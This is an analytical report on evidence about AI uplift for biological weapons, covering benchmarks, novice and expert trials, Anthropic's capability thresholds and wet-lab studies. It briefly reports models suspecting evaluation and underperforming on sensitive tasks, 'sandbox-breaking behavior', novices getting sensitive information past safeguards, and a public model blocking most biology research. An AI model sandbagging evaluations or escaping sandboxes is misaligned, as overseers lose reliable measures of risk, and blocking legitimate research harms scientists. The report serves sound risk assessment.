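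Once every new model answers a benchmark question correctly, the question cannot show whether the next model is better. RAND's *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) examined this problem using item response theory, which estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. It found that many tasks no longer provide information, but that a set of hard ones still does, and that recent models had gained mostly on those. This counts against the idea that rising scores only reflect better recall of easy facts. RAND describes the hard tasks as "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks", so their connection to actual danger is still a hypothesis.

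Models also still fail many tasks that resemble a scientist's work. OpenAI's *LifeSciBench* (2026), which does not test misuse, sets professional life-science tasks, each with a marking scheme written by experts. The best of five models passed 36.1% of the tasks, and all five failed the same 171 tasks, nearly a quarter of the total. A model can therefore outscore virologists on a multiple-choice test and still fail most of the tasks a working biologist might give it.

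Long answers are closer to what an attacker would need than multiple-choice answers, but they are harder to mark. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues at RAND (2025) used software to mark a model's step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures. The instructions were relevant, but the researchers said they would need a more rigorous study to know how accurate the marking was. Expert markers are slow and expensive, which helps explain why developers use multiple-choice tests so much.

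### Fifty-seven novices

Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, tested novices with and without LLMs. They defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between tasks with and without LLMs so that each served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did the longer computing tasks, usually one each, either with or without LLMs. Those without LLMs could search the web but not use its AI features. Those with LLMs could use several leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

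The headline figure, that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Novices without LLMs were right about 5% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues report just over 17% for novices with them, which is about three and a half times as often. That is a large effect, though novices with LLMs still got more than four in five answers wrong.

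Novices with LLMs also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, including the virology test (27.7% against 22.2%). The experts had at most half an hour for each question, so part of the novices' lead may come from having more time. The experts scored higher on the fourth benchmark, which covers molecular biology (32.5% against 25.3%).

LLMs helped novices on every benchmark except a long virology task, on which novices scored 0.53 with LLMs and 0.58 without them. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suggest that participants therefore had to read the right source rather than find it. If they are right, much of the help a model gives a novice is in finding the right document quickly. But the task is weak evidence for any explanation, because the researchers accidentally left a required part of the prompt out of the participants'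 instructions and some models refused to answer.

On most of the benchmarks, the best model alone did better than novices using models. In molecular biology, for example, the models alone scored 49.2%, almost double the novices' score with them. The novices may have trusted the models too little, but they had no reliable way of knowing when to trust them. When LLM users said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally certain people without LLMs.

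Ten people is a small number for the written tests, even if each answered many questions. Some participants had experience testing language models and writing prompts, so they may have used the models better than most people would. Everyone knew whether they had a model, which could have affected how hard they tried. These limitations are unlikely to explain a threefold difference in accuracy, but they make its exact size uncertain.

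Another widely quoted figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who say that 89.6% of participants with LLMs had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The figure is weaker than it looks because it comes from an analysis of what participants wrote and counts those who gave no indication of difficulty. It would include a participant who met a refusal and did not mention it. Even so, refusals hampered these novices much less than they had hampered the RAND teams that used LLM A.

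### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has published more detail about its biological tests than other developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one controlled trial at Anthropic and none at six other companies, but it omitted older studies such as OpenAI's from 2024.

To test Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic hired participants through two contractors, put them in groups of 8 to 10, and gave them up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. The control group averaged 25%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high, or about 63%. Outsiders have not seen the rubric, so they cannot tell whether a plan that scored 63% would have had any chance of working. For a trial of an earlier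 model, Anthropic did report that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

Ho and Berg found an apparent inconsistency in the scale. Anthropic had said that a fivefold gain would mean significant additional risk, but five times the baseline score of 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible gain is fourfold, so even a perfect plan from every participant would not have reached the threshold. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, which would have settled the question without helping an attacker.

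For later models, Anthropic used a different task and more highly trained people. Biologists with doctorates, but no expertise in weapons or defence, had 16 working hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult, previously published virology task. Ten participants using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as a control group of eleven. Twelve participants using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 of the available points, compared with 0.37 for six people who had only the internet. The resulting ratio of about 1.7 is lower than the ratios for the two older models, but this does not mean that Mythos Preview helped less, because the Opus 4 trial used another task and a control score of 0.37 limits the ratio to at most 2.7.

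A protocol can have a high average score on the rubric and still fail. Anthropic's graders also checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Participants made an average of 5.6 of these with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two, as did the best with Opus 4.6, and no participant wrote a complete protocol. In five runs without a human participant, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0, about the same as when biologists used it. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a result below 1.8 would be notable. Anthropic also said that even a perfect protocol would leave a significant gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out, because it is hard for experts too.

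For a forecast, the number of critical failures matters more than the average score. If all 18 failures were equally likely and independent, about one protocol in 3,700 would have no critical failure at an average of 6.6 failures, about one in 140 at an average of 4.3, and about one in seven at an average of 1.8 (own calculation). Real failures are not independent, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they illustrate how models could improve for several generations while working protocols remained too rare to turn up in a trial of a dozen people, and how such protocols could then become common quite quickly.

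In another Anthropic trial, ten biologists spent up to 16 hours using Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. External graders did not judge any plan to be both greatly helped by the model and likely to succeed. They found the results consistent with those of earlier models and noticed that Mythos Preview sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

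Specialists got more help from the models. More than a dozen experts, including virologists and biosecurity researchers, questioned Mythos Preview about each stage of making a weapon and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave a 4, which would have meant help at the level of a world-leading specialist. The experts could put together largely feasible scenarios with the model. Anthropic says experts can find credible routes without AI, so this result shows little about uplift.

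### The newest exercises

In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic described a test of whether Mythos 5.1 could stand in for scarce expertise. The task was to defend a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Five biologists with doctorates, two of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with someone skilled in using LLMs. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The organisation that ran the exercise concluded that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

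The study's design does not support that conclusion. All five teams had the model, so nobody knows how large the gap would have been without it. With so few teams, even if the two specialist teams had taken the top two places, the result would not have been statistically significant, because chance alone would produce that ranking one time in ten if expertise made no difference. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but RAND's 2024 study had shown that people can be pleased with a chatbot and still write a poor plan.

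Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to its system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, released in September. Of the 16 participants, 13 in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These figures suggest that the model saves a lot of time on reading and analysis, though the time saved is the graders' guess, not a comparison with a group that worked without it.

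### Who crossed which threshold

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer has said it will add safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for its stricter protections was the ability to substantially help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The company first applied those protections, which include better security against theft and systems that detect and block dangerous requests, to Claude Opus 4. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

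OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. As a precaution, it gave a "High" rating for biology to ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. Under OpenAI's policy, that rating is for models that could meaningfully help novices cause severe biological harm.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers known weapons and is close to the old threshold. The higher one, CB-2, covers new weapons that could do far more damage than known ones. Anthropic's published decisions on both thresholds, starting with Opus 4, are as follows.

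| Date | Model | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out the earlier version | |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Hard to be confident", safeguards on | Not crossed |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed, but "a much less clear judgment" |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |
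| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |

Treating a threshold as crossed is a decision about safeguards. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the lower threshold, and that it conservatively assumes so. Mythos Preview reached one of Anthropic's own markers, a median expert rating of 2, but missed another, fewer than 1.8 critical failures in the protocol trial, by a wide margin. Readers who hear that Claude "crossed the bioweapons threshold" are likely to imagine a much more definite finding than Anthropic reported.

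Anthropic changed the wording of its higher threshold during 2026. In April, it defined the threshold as the ability to significantly help teams with moderate resources and expert support create weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. It acknowledged that on "a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such teams significant help by making them more productive, and said it would probably revise the text. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. By September, the definition required a model to replace the scarce specialists whose absence is now the main barrier. The new definition describes a clearer danger and is easier to test, but it is harder to meet.

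Anthropic also measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. This is a sensible baseline for judging how much AI as a whole has changed the risk, but it can't be used to measure what one more model adds when rival models already offer similar help. A government deciding whether a developer may publish a model's weights needs to know both.

### What the tests leave out

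Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biological tests by June 2025. Four of the companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, appeared to have published nothing. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg argued that a model that fails a benchmark probably adds little risk, but one that passes may still be of little use in the real world. The other tests were often described so briefly that outsiders could not check what they measured. Almost none of the tests covered the physical side of making a weapon, such as hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that LLMs can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

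Although Ho and Berg shared the critics' view of the evidence, they thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Opus 4. They reasoned that the tests covered a decent part of the process and did not rule out the danger. They also thought sceptics might be overstating the physical obstacles, since many people already have access to laboratories.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues has since partly answered their main complaint, that physical tests were missing. It found no improvement on its main outcome. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks may overstate how much models help untrained people, but also that their own trial may understate what more proficient novices could do.

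Another objection, only partly true, is that developers grade their own tests. Deloitte graded the Opus 4 plans, and external experts graded the attack plans written with Mythos Preview, but Anthropic chose the tasks, kept the rubrics private and decided what the results meant. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), written by outside researchers, agreed that this model had probably not crossed the higher threshold. It objected that the decision depended heavily on the subjective judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although the company had given outsiders a version to test for other dangers. The review also suggested that one automated test understated the model's ability, because it estimated that the human competitors had two to ten times the model's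 resources.

It is unclear which way self-marking would bias the results. Ho and Berg suggested that companies have a reason to test or report too little, because finding danger slows a release. Critics of the warnings usually suspect the opposite, that companies exaggerate danger to make their products look powerful or to encourage regulation that suits them. An outside examiner with access to the private data would help against either bias.

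Small samples cast less doubt on whether an effect exists than they did in 2024, because several trials with different people and tasks all found large gains. They are a bigger problem for estimating its size. A trial with 6 people in one group and 12 in the other has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 1.5 standard deviations (own calculation), so the measured gains, like OpenAI's in 2024, may be too high. Results also fluctuate between groups. Participants with Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than those with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had three days instead of four to use their 16 hours, or because ten people are too few for a stable average.

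The newest concern is that models notice they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a biology test, the main concern would be that a model deliberately does worse when it suspects an evaluation. Anthropic uses versions without safeguards for its hardest biological tests, but in September it reported that such a version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of sensitive tasks. The company did not think this significantly affected its conclusions. If it did, the model's true abilities would be higher than reported, which would strengthen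 the case for concern.

Thezvi accepts that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the higher threshold but asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. The company had named some such results in April, including a top rating from at least a third of the experts. Thezvi also worries that each model will look like a modest improvement on the last, and doubts that Anthropic's methods would foresee a sudden jump. His worry would be justified if working protocols became common as abruptly as in the simplified calculation above.

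### Present help, future help and what to do

The results support the limited claim that current models help novices answer hard biology questions and help trained biologists write better protocols. Both effects are large enough to be credible despite objections about sample size. The modest gain OpenAI found in 2024 now looks like an early sign of these effects. The tests do not support the claim that models already let attackers do things they could not do before, because the participants' protocols and plans still had critical flaws and none of the participants tried to carry anything out.

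Of the institutions' claims, their 2023 forecast that later models would be more accurate and more useful has gained the most support. By 2026, tests had confirmed it for written work. Ellison and colleagues' finding that the gains come on hard questions also supports the institutions' case. The tests still cannot establish whether attackers fail because they lack good written advice.

The most important consequence for the policy claim is that developers can no longer cite weak models as a reason for doing nothing. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's work on tests of dangerous abilities, drew this conclusion in 2025, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*. He also argued that other companies would soon match Claude Opus 4's abilities, and that one of them might publish its model's weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's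 first reasoning model within months and made its own freely available. Anthropic's trials are relevant to the possible publication of weights because participants used versions without safeguards.

Safeguards also hinder researchers who mean no harm. The publicly available Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes the requests to an older model, although Help Net Security reports that it blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the less restricted version is open only to organisations the company has vetted. Virology test scores are not enough to judge whether these restrictions are justified, because they measure neither the research that biologists lose nor the chance that an attacker would have succeeded.

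## Is knowledge what stops people from making biological weapons?

A better written answer from a chatbot makes an attack more likely only if the attacker would have failed without it. Scholars of past weapons programmes argued long before ChatGPT that information was easier to get than practical skill and good organisation. If they are right, a chatbot can outscore virologists on a test without making an attack much more likely. Two laboratory trials have since examined part of this argument. In the larger one, novices with LLMs were no more likely to complete the work than novices with only the internet, but a later analysis of their chats suggests that wrong advice from the models was part of the reason.

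### The argument from tacit knowledge

Lentzos and colleagues applied the argument to AI in September 2024. They wrote that nuclear weapons depend on materials with predictable physical properties, whereas pathogens are alive, evolve, and react to how people handle them. Developers therefore have to solve unexpected problems by trial and error, so the skill to work with pathogens is a greater barrier than obtaining them. If the work were simple, they argued, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded at it. No deliberate use of disease has had a major impact on a conflict, and violent groups have used only basic methods, such as a cult's poisoning of salad bars. Lentzos and colleagues thought AI might help an attacker looking for information, and called the anticipated risk "hypothetical".

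Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, examined state weapons programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and concluded that gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success. For her later book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and studied archives. She found that development was slow, difficult and expensive, and rarely achieved the expected results however much a government invested. She subtitled the chapter on the American programme "scientific progress, operational failure" and the one on the Soviet programme "failed integration". Both governments had money and trained scientists, so she looked for the causes of failure in organisation and management as well as in individual skill.

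According to Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Kathleen Vogel helped bring the idea of tacit knowledge into this field. Adalja, a physician who lectured on biological threats, used to tell audiences how accessible the materials and methods were. Almost every time, somebody asked why no large attack had happened, and he had no answer that satisfied him. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book offered one. More recently, Olvera made the same point about AI in *Tacit Knowledge*, arguing that laboratory skills include muscle memory and sense memory, which people learn from a mentor at the bench and not by reading the entire internet.

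Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that Sandbrink discussed, strongly supports this argument. It had money and scientifically trained followers, and it clearly wanted to kill, but its biological weapons failed. The attack that killed more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway in 1995 used a chemical weapon. If such a group could not do the biological work, a beginner alone with a chatbot seems much less likely to manage it. Sandbrink's reading is that the lead scientist misunderstood a fact ChatGPT could have explained. Both explanations could be true, since the cult may have lacked both the fact and the skill. Its failure doesn't show how far it would have got if it had lacked only one.

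Attacks are also rare. RAND's 2024 report counted 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks, which is about 0.017%, or one in 5,800. (The percentage printed in the report is wrong.)

### How much can a short record show?

The rarity of biological attacks does not by itself show that skill is the obstacle. Perhaps few people want to use disease as a weapon, or those who want to kill choose guns and bombs because they are simpler. Only failed attempts are evidence of difficulty, and there have been few serious ones. Suppose three groups seriously tried to start an epidemic and all failed. Even if each attempt had a 63% chance of success, three failures in a row would happen one time in twenty. Thirty straight failures would, by the same reasoning, rule out success rates above about 10% (own calculation). The historical record may be enough to reject the claim that biological weapons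 are easy to make, but it cannot distinguish a one in a thousand chance of success from a one in twenty chance.

The state programmes also had different aims from the attackers whom NTI and the MIT researchers feared. A government that wants a battlefield weapon needs to produce it in quantity and deliver it predictably. Someone trying to start an epidemic would rely on the disease to spread, so the programmes' failures in mass production and delivery are less reassuring about that threat. Their failures in handling living material are relevant to both kinds of attack.

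The barrier may also be getting lower. Revill and Jefferson, who study biological weapons, argue that information and communications technology has already partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. A video may now show a laboratory technique that once had to be taught in person. The models' high scores on SecureBio's virology test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, are consistent with this view. If a written answer can solve a problem that scientists used to learn about only at the bench, at least some of that knowledge can be put into words. But the scores do not show that a novice could recognise the problem, describe it to the model and carry out the remedy.

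Machines might take over some of the handwork. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology with software, leading models matched or exceeded human experts. The researchers also checked one result in a real laboratory, where a liquid-handling robot followed an OpenAI model's instructions and successfully joined pieces of DNA. This is direct evidence that a model and a robot can replace human hands for one routine step, but much weaker evidence about the unpredictable work that Lentzos and colleagues described. An attacker would also need access to the robot.

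The tacit-knowledge argument is also weaker for trained people, who already have many of the manual skills. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, AI could help such people move into neighbouring fields, a view NTI had recorded in 2023. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's findings are a reason not to expect too much, since the state programmes employed trained people and often failed anyway.

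### One hundred and fifty-three novices

Researchers can observe novices directly instead of relying on historical cases. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial that Hong and colleagues reported. The participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. Over eight weeks, they came to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

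The tasks used harmless materials to simulate the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. In the three core tasks, participants had to keep human cells alive and growing, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and had them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard. Many novices could not measure small volumes of liquid accurately at first, and on the second day the researchers relaxed the requirement for advancing to later tasks.

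Four of the 77 participants with LLMs (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

Almost everybody had expected a clear benefit. While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict its results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports their median answers. The table compares them with the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when they chose the size of the trial.

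| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate forecasts, expecting nearly a third of novices to succeed with only the internet. After years of doing these procedures, they may have forgotten how hard they were to learn. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but it is a reason to be careful with the expert opinions on which the warnings of 2023 largely relied.

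### Why both sides can cite the trial

Critics of the warnings can point to the main result from Hong and colleagues, that models which outscored virologists on written tests did not help novices finish the laboratory work. More than nine in ten participants in each group failed, although they had a laboratory, materials and no reason to hide. An attacker would also have to obtain the laboratory and materials and work in secret, which the study did not test.

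A defender can answer that the trial had little power because so few people succeeded. If LLMs had nearly doubled the true success rate, from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the improvement, though an increase of that size would matter a great deal if many people were trying. Even a rise to about 17% would have gone undetected roughly a quarter of the time. These figures are Hong and colleagues' power estimates, converted here from odds ratios to success rates.

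The defender can also point to smaller signs that LLMs helped. In the cell task, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059) but was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions. The LLM group also finished this task about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps across the tasks after pipetting, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

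Hong and colleagues combined this evidence by fitting a statistical model to all five tasks, including a pipetting test and a measurement task outside the core sequence. They estimated that LLMs raise the chance of success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and even a lower chance of success, but under the model, the probability that the effect was positive was 85.5%. For the three core tasks alone, the estimate was 1.32, again with an interval that included no effect. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main test they had registered in advance.

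Critics of the warnings can correctly cite the trial's success rates of 5.2% against 6.6%, which suggest that LLMs did not help, while defenders can correctly cite its 1.4-fold estimate, which suggests a gain of 40%. The trial gives good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It also makes gains of more than about 2.6-fold on a typical task unlikely. It remains uncertain whether the models gave a modest boost, though on balance the partial results suggest they did.

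The conditions could bias the estimate in either direction. Participants could not study at home, and a determined attacker would have had more than 156 hours. Forty per cent of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph to the model. But the researchers had also simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warned against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

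Industry money did not obviously shape the trial's outcome. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial, along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board and commented on the design, but they had no authority over it. The board also included a Kathleen Vogel, and Adalja credits a scholar of that name with the tacit-knowledge point.

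### Was it the hands or the advice?

The tacit-knowledge argument predicts that novices will fail mainly at manual work. But more than half the novices completed the cell task with only the internet, even though the task depends on keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that tacit knowledge would make the task difficult.

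Sandbrink had expected chatbots to help more with troubleshooting than with manual skill, but the trial gives his prediction little support. The clearest gain came in the cell task, for which participants could get usable step-by-step instructions. The models helped much less with assembling DNA, part of which people do entirely on a computer, and often gave wrong sequences and suggested the wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

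In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and Sanders, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which examined these mistakes using the LLM group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 participants who requested materials had chosen correctly and 12 went on to succeed, which implied that about four in five failed at the hands-on stage. But the notebooks showed that many participants had ordered several options, including the right one, and then used a wrong one. Only 33 used the right pieces of DNA in their last attempt, and four of these used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

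This recount changes the interpretation of the trial considerably. If 12 of 56 well-prepared novices succeeded, manual skill looks like the main obstacle, but if the right figure is 12 of the 29 who chose correctly before the laboratory work, wrong choices account for a large part of the failures. The others would probably have succeeded less than 41% of the time even with the right choices, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose wrongly might have failed anyway. The recount also covers only the LLM group, so it explains why people with a model failed but does not by itself measure uplift.

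The researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better, so they think a new trial could find greater uplift. That forecast is reasonable, and it weakens the 2025 result as evidence that better models will not help. But the researchers showed that newer models give better advice, not that novices with better advice finish the work, and most of the 29 who had the right pieces and method still failed.

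### A pilot with ten people

The other published trial's result is slightly more worrying, but the trial was far too small to be strong evidence. Romero-Severson and colleagues ran it at Los Alamos National Laboratory and described it in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

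On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the steps, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about half the time (own calculation). After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. But not everyone who completed the steps had made the protein. The results table shows confirmed protein for three people with ChatGPT and two without.

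Staff helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups and makes them harder to compare. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledged that their task was too easy to reveal much uplift, because most people could do it without AI. The Massachusetts trial had nearly the opposite problem, since its full sequence was too hard for almost everyone. Finding a task of the right difficulty is one of the main practical problems in this research.

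The pilot was more useful for what the staff observed. In preparatory sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The text version used in the trial didn't make this mistake, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that studies like theirs should focus on recording how and where people go wrong rather than on reaching statistical significance. That advice suits a study of ten people, but settling a public dispute about whether AI helps requires a comparison large enough to show a difference.

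### Why written scores and laboratory results diverge

Zhang and colleagues found a ratio of 4.16 on written tasks, while Hong and colleagues estimated 1.4 in the laboratory. Part of the gap arises because 4.16 is a ratio of odds and 1.4 is a ratio of success rates. The result for the cell task, 68.8% against 55.3%, is 1.25 as a ratio of rates and about 1.8 as a ratio of odds (own calculation). The written gain is still much bigger when both are in the same units.

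Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the details that matter, so the model starts with a good description of the problem. A novice with a failing experiment has to notice that something is wrong, guess which details are relevant and then judge the reply. Hong and colleagues think novices may have lacked the knowledge to spot wrong answers or ask good follow-up questions. Practice with chatbots may not be enough to fix this, since participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at the cell task. Over the eight weeks, participants with LLMs came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that an LLM would have helped.

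Evidence in the lab is also messier than the figures in published papers. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks because everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI says existing tests may miss this ambiguity because they use charts and images selected for scientific papers. Both groups in the Massachusetts trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Watching a skilled person do something may teach more than reading an accurate description of it.

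Mistakes also accumulate in the laboratory. If a procedure needs ten decisions and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, a person who follows every answer will get all ten right 35% of the time. At 97% per decision, that rises to 74% (own calculation). A model could therefore answer separate questions well and still guide someone poorly through a long procedure. As with the critical failures in Anthropic's protocol trials, a modest rise in accuracy could later make a large difference. People can try again in real work, so their chances are better than in this example, but each repeat may take days.

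Professional scientists seem to face a similar gap. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Trained people can ask good questions and recognise bad answers, so the novices' inexperience cannot be the only explanation of the gap.

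### The trials that nobody has published

By November 2026, no laboratory trial appeared to have compared people with and without that year's models, and none had tested trained biologists. The closest work with experts, such as Anthropic's protocol trials, was done on paper. In a project by OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, GPT-5 improved a common laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments. This shows that a model can contribute to practical work, but the project had no comparison group, so it does not show how much a model improves a person's performance.

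Money is not the main reason for the gap, according to one of the Massachusetts trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to some leading biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year. Four leading models came out while it was running. The author proposes running such trials about twice a year, but warns that trials with experts will be much harder because teams of specialists are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the work is new, and studying dangerous research needs stricter oversight.

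After learning the 2025 result, forecasters expected a repeat trial to have a similar one. Their median forecast for the success rate with LLMs was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before SecureBio and RAND published the recount of the DNA task, and the recount gives some reason to expect faster improvement.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a laboratory result would change their estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. When forecasters imagined a new trial in which 25% succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The estimate should not rise in proportion to the success rate, because it includes accidents in ordinary research, and because someone who can do the laboratory work still has to want to cause an epidemic.

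## How did each side revise its view?

RAND published the best-known null result in this dispute in January 2024. By August 2026, it had also published a claim that AI models can already guide people towards biological weapons, and a report whose lead author thought that most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. Other biosecurity institutions also made stronger claims about what chatbots can explain, but most remained cautious about whether those explanations would enable anyone to carry out an attack. The critics have said much less about the newer tests. Their 2024 claim that experts had reached a settled view did not hold up, although researchers have since adopted the comparison they asked for, with people who have only the internet.

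### RAND after the null result

RAND (2024) proposed that any repeat of its exercise use more models and researchers and reduce irrelevant differences between teams. But most of RAND's later work on AI and biology tested models without human participants, so it shows what models can do rather than what people achieve with them.

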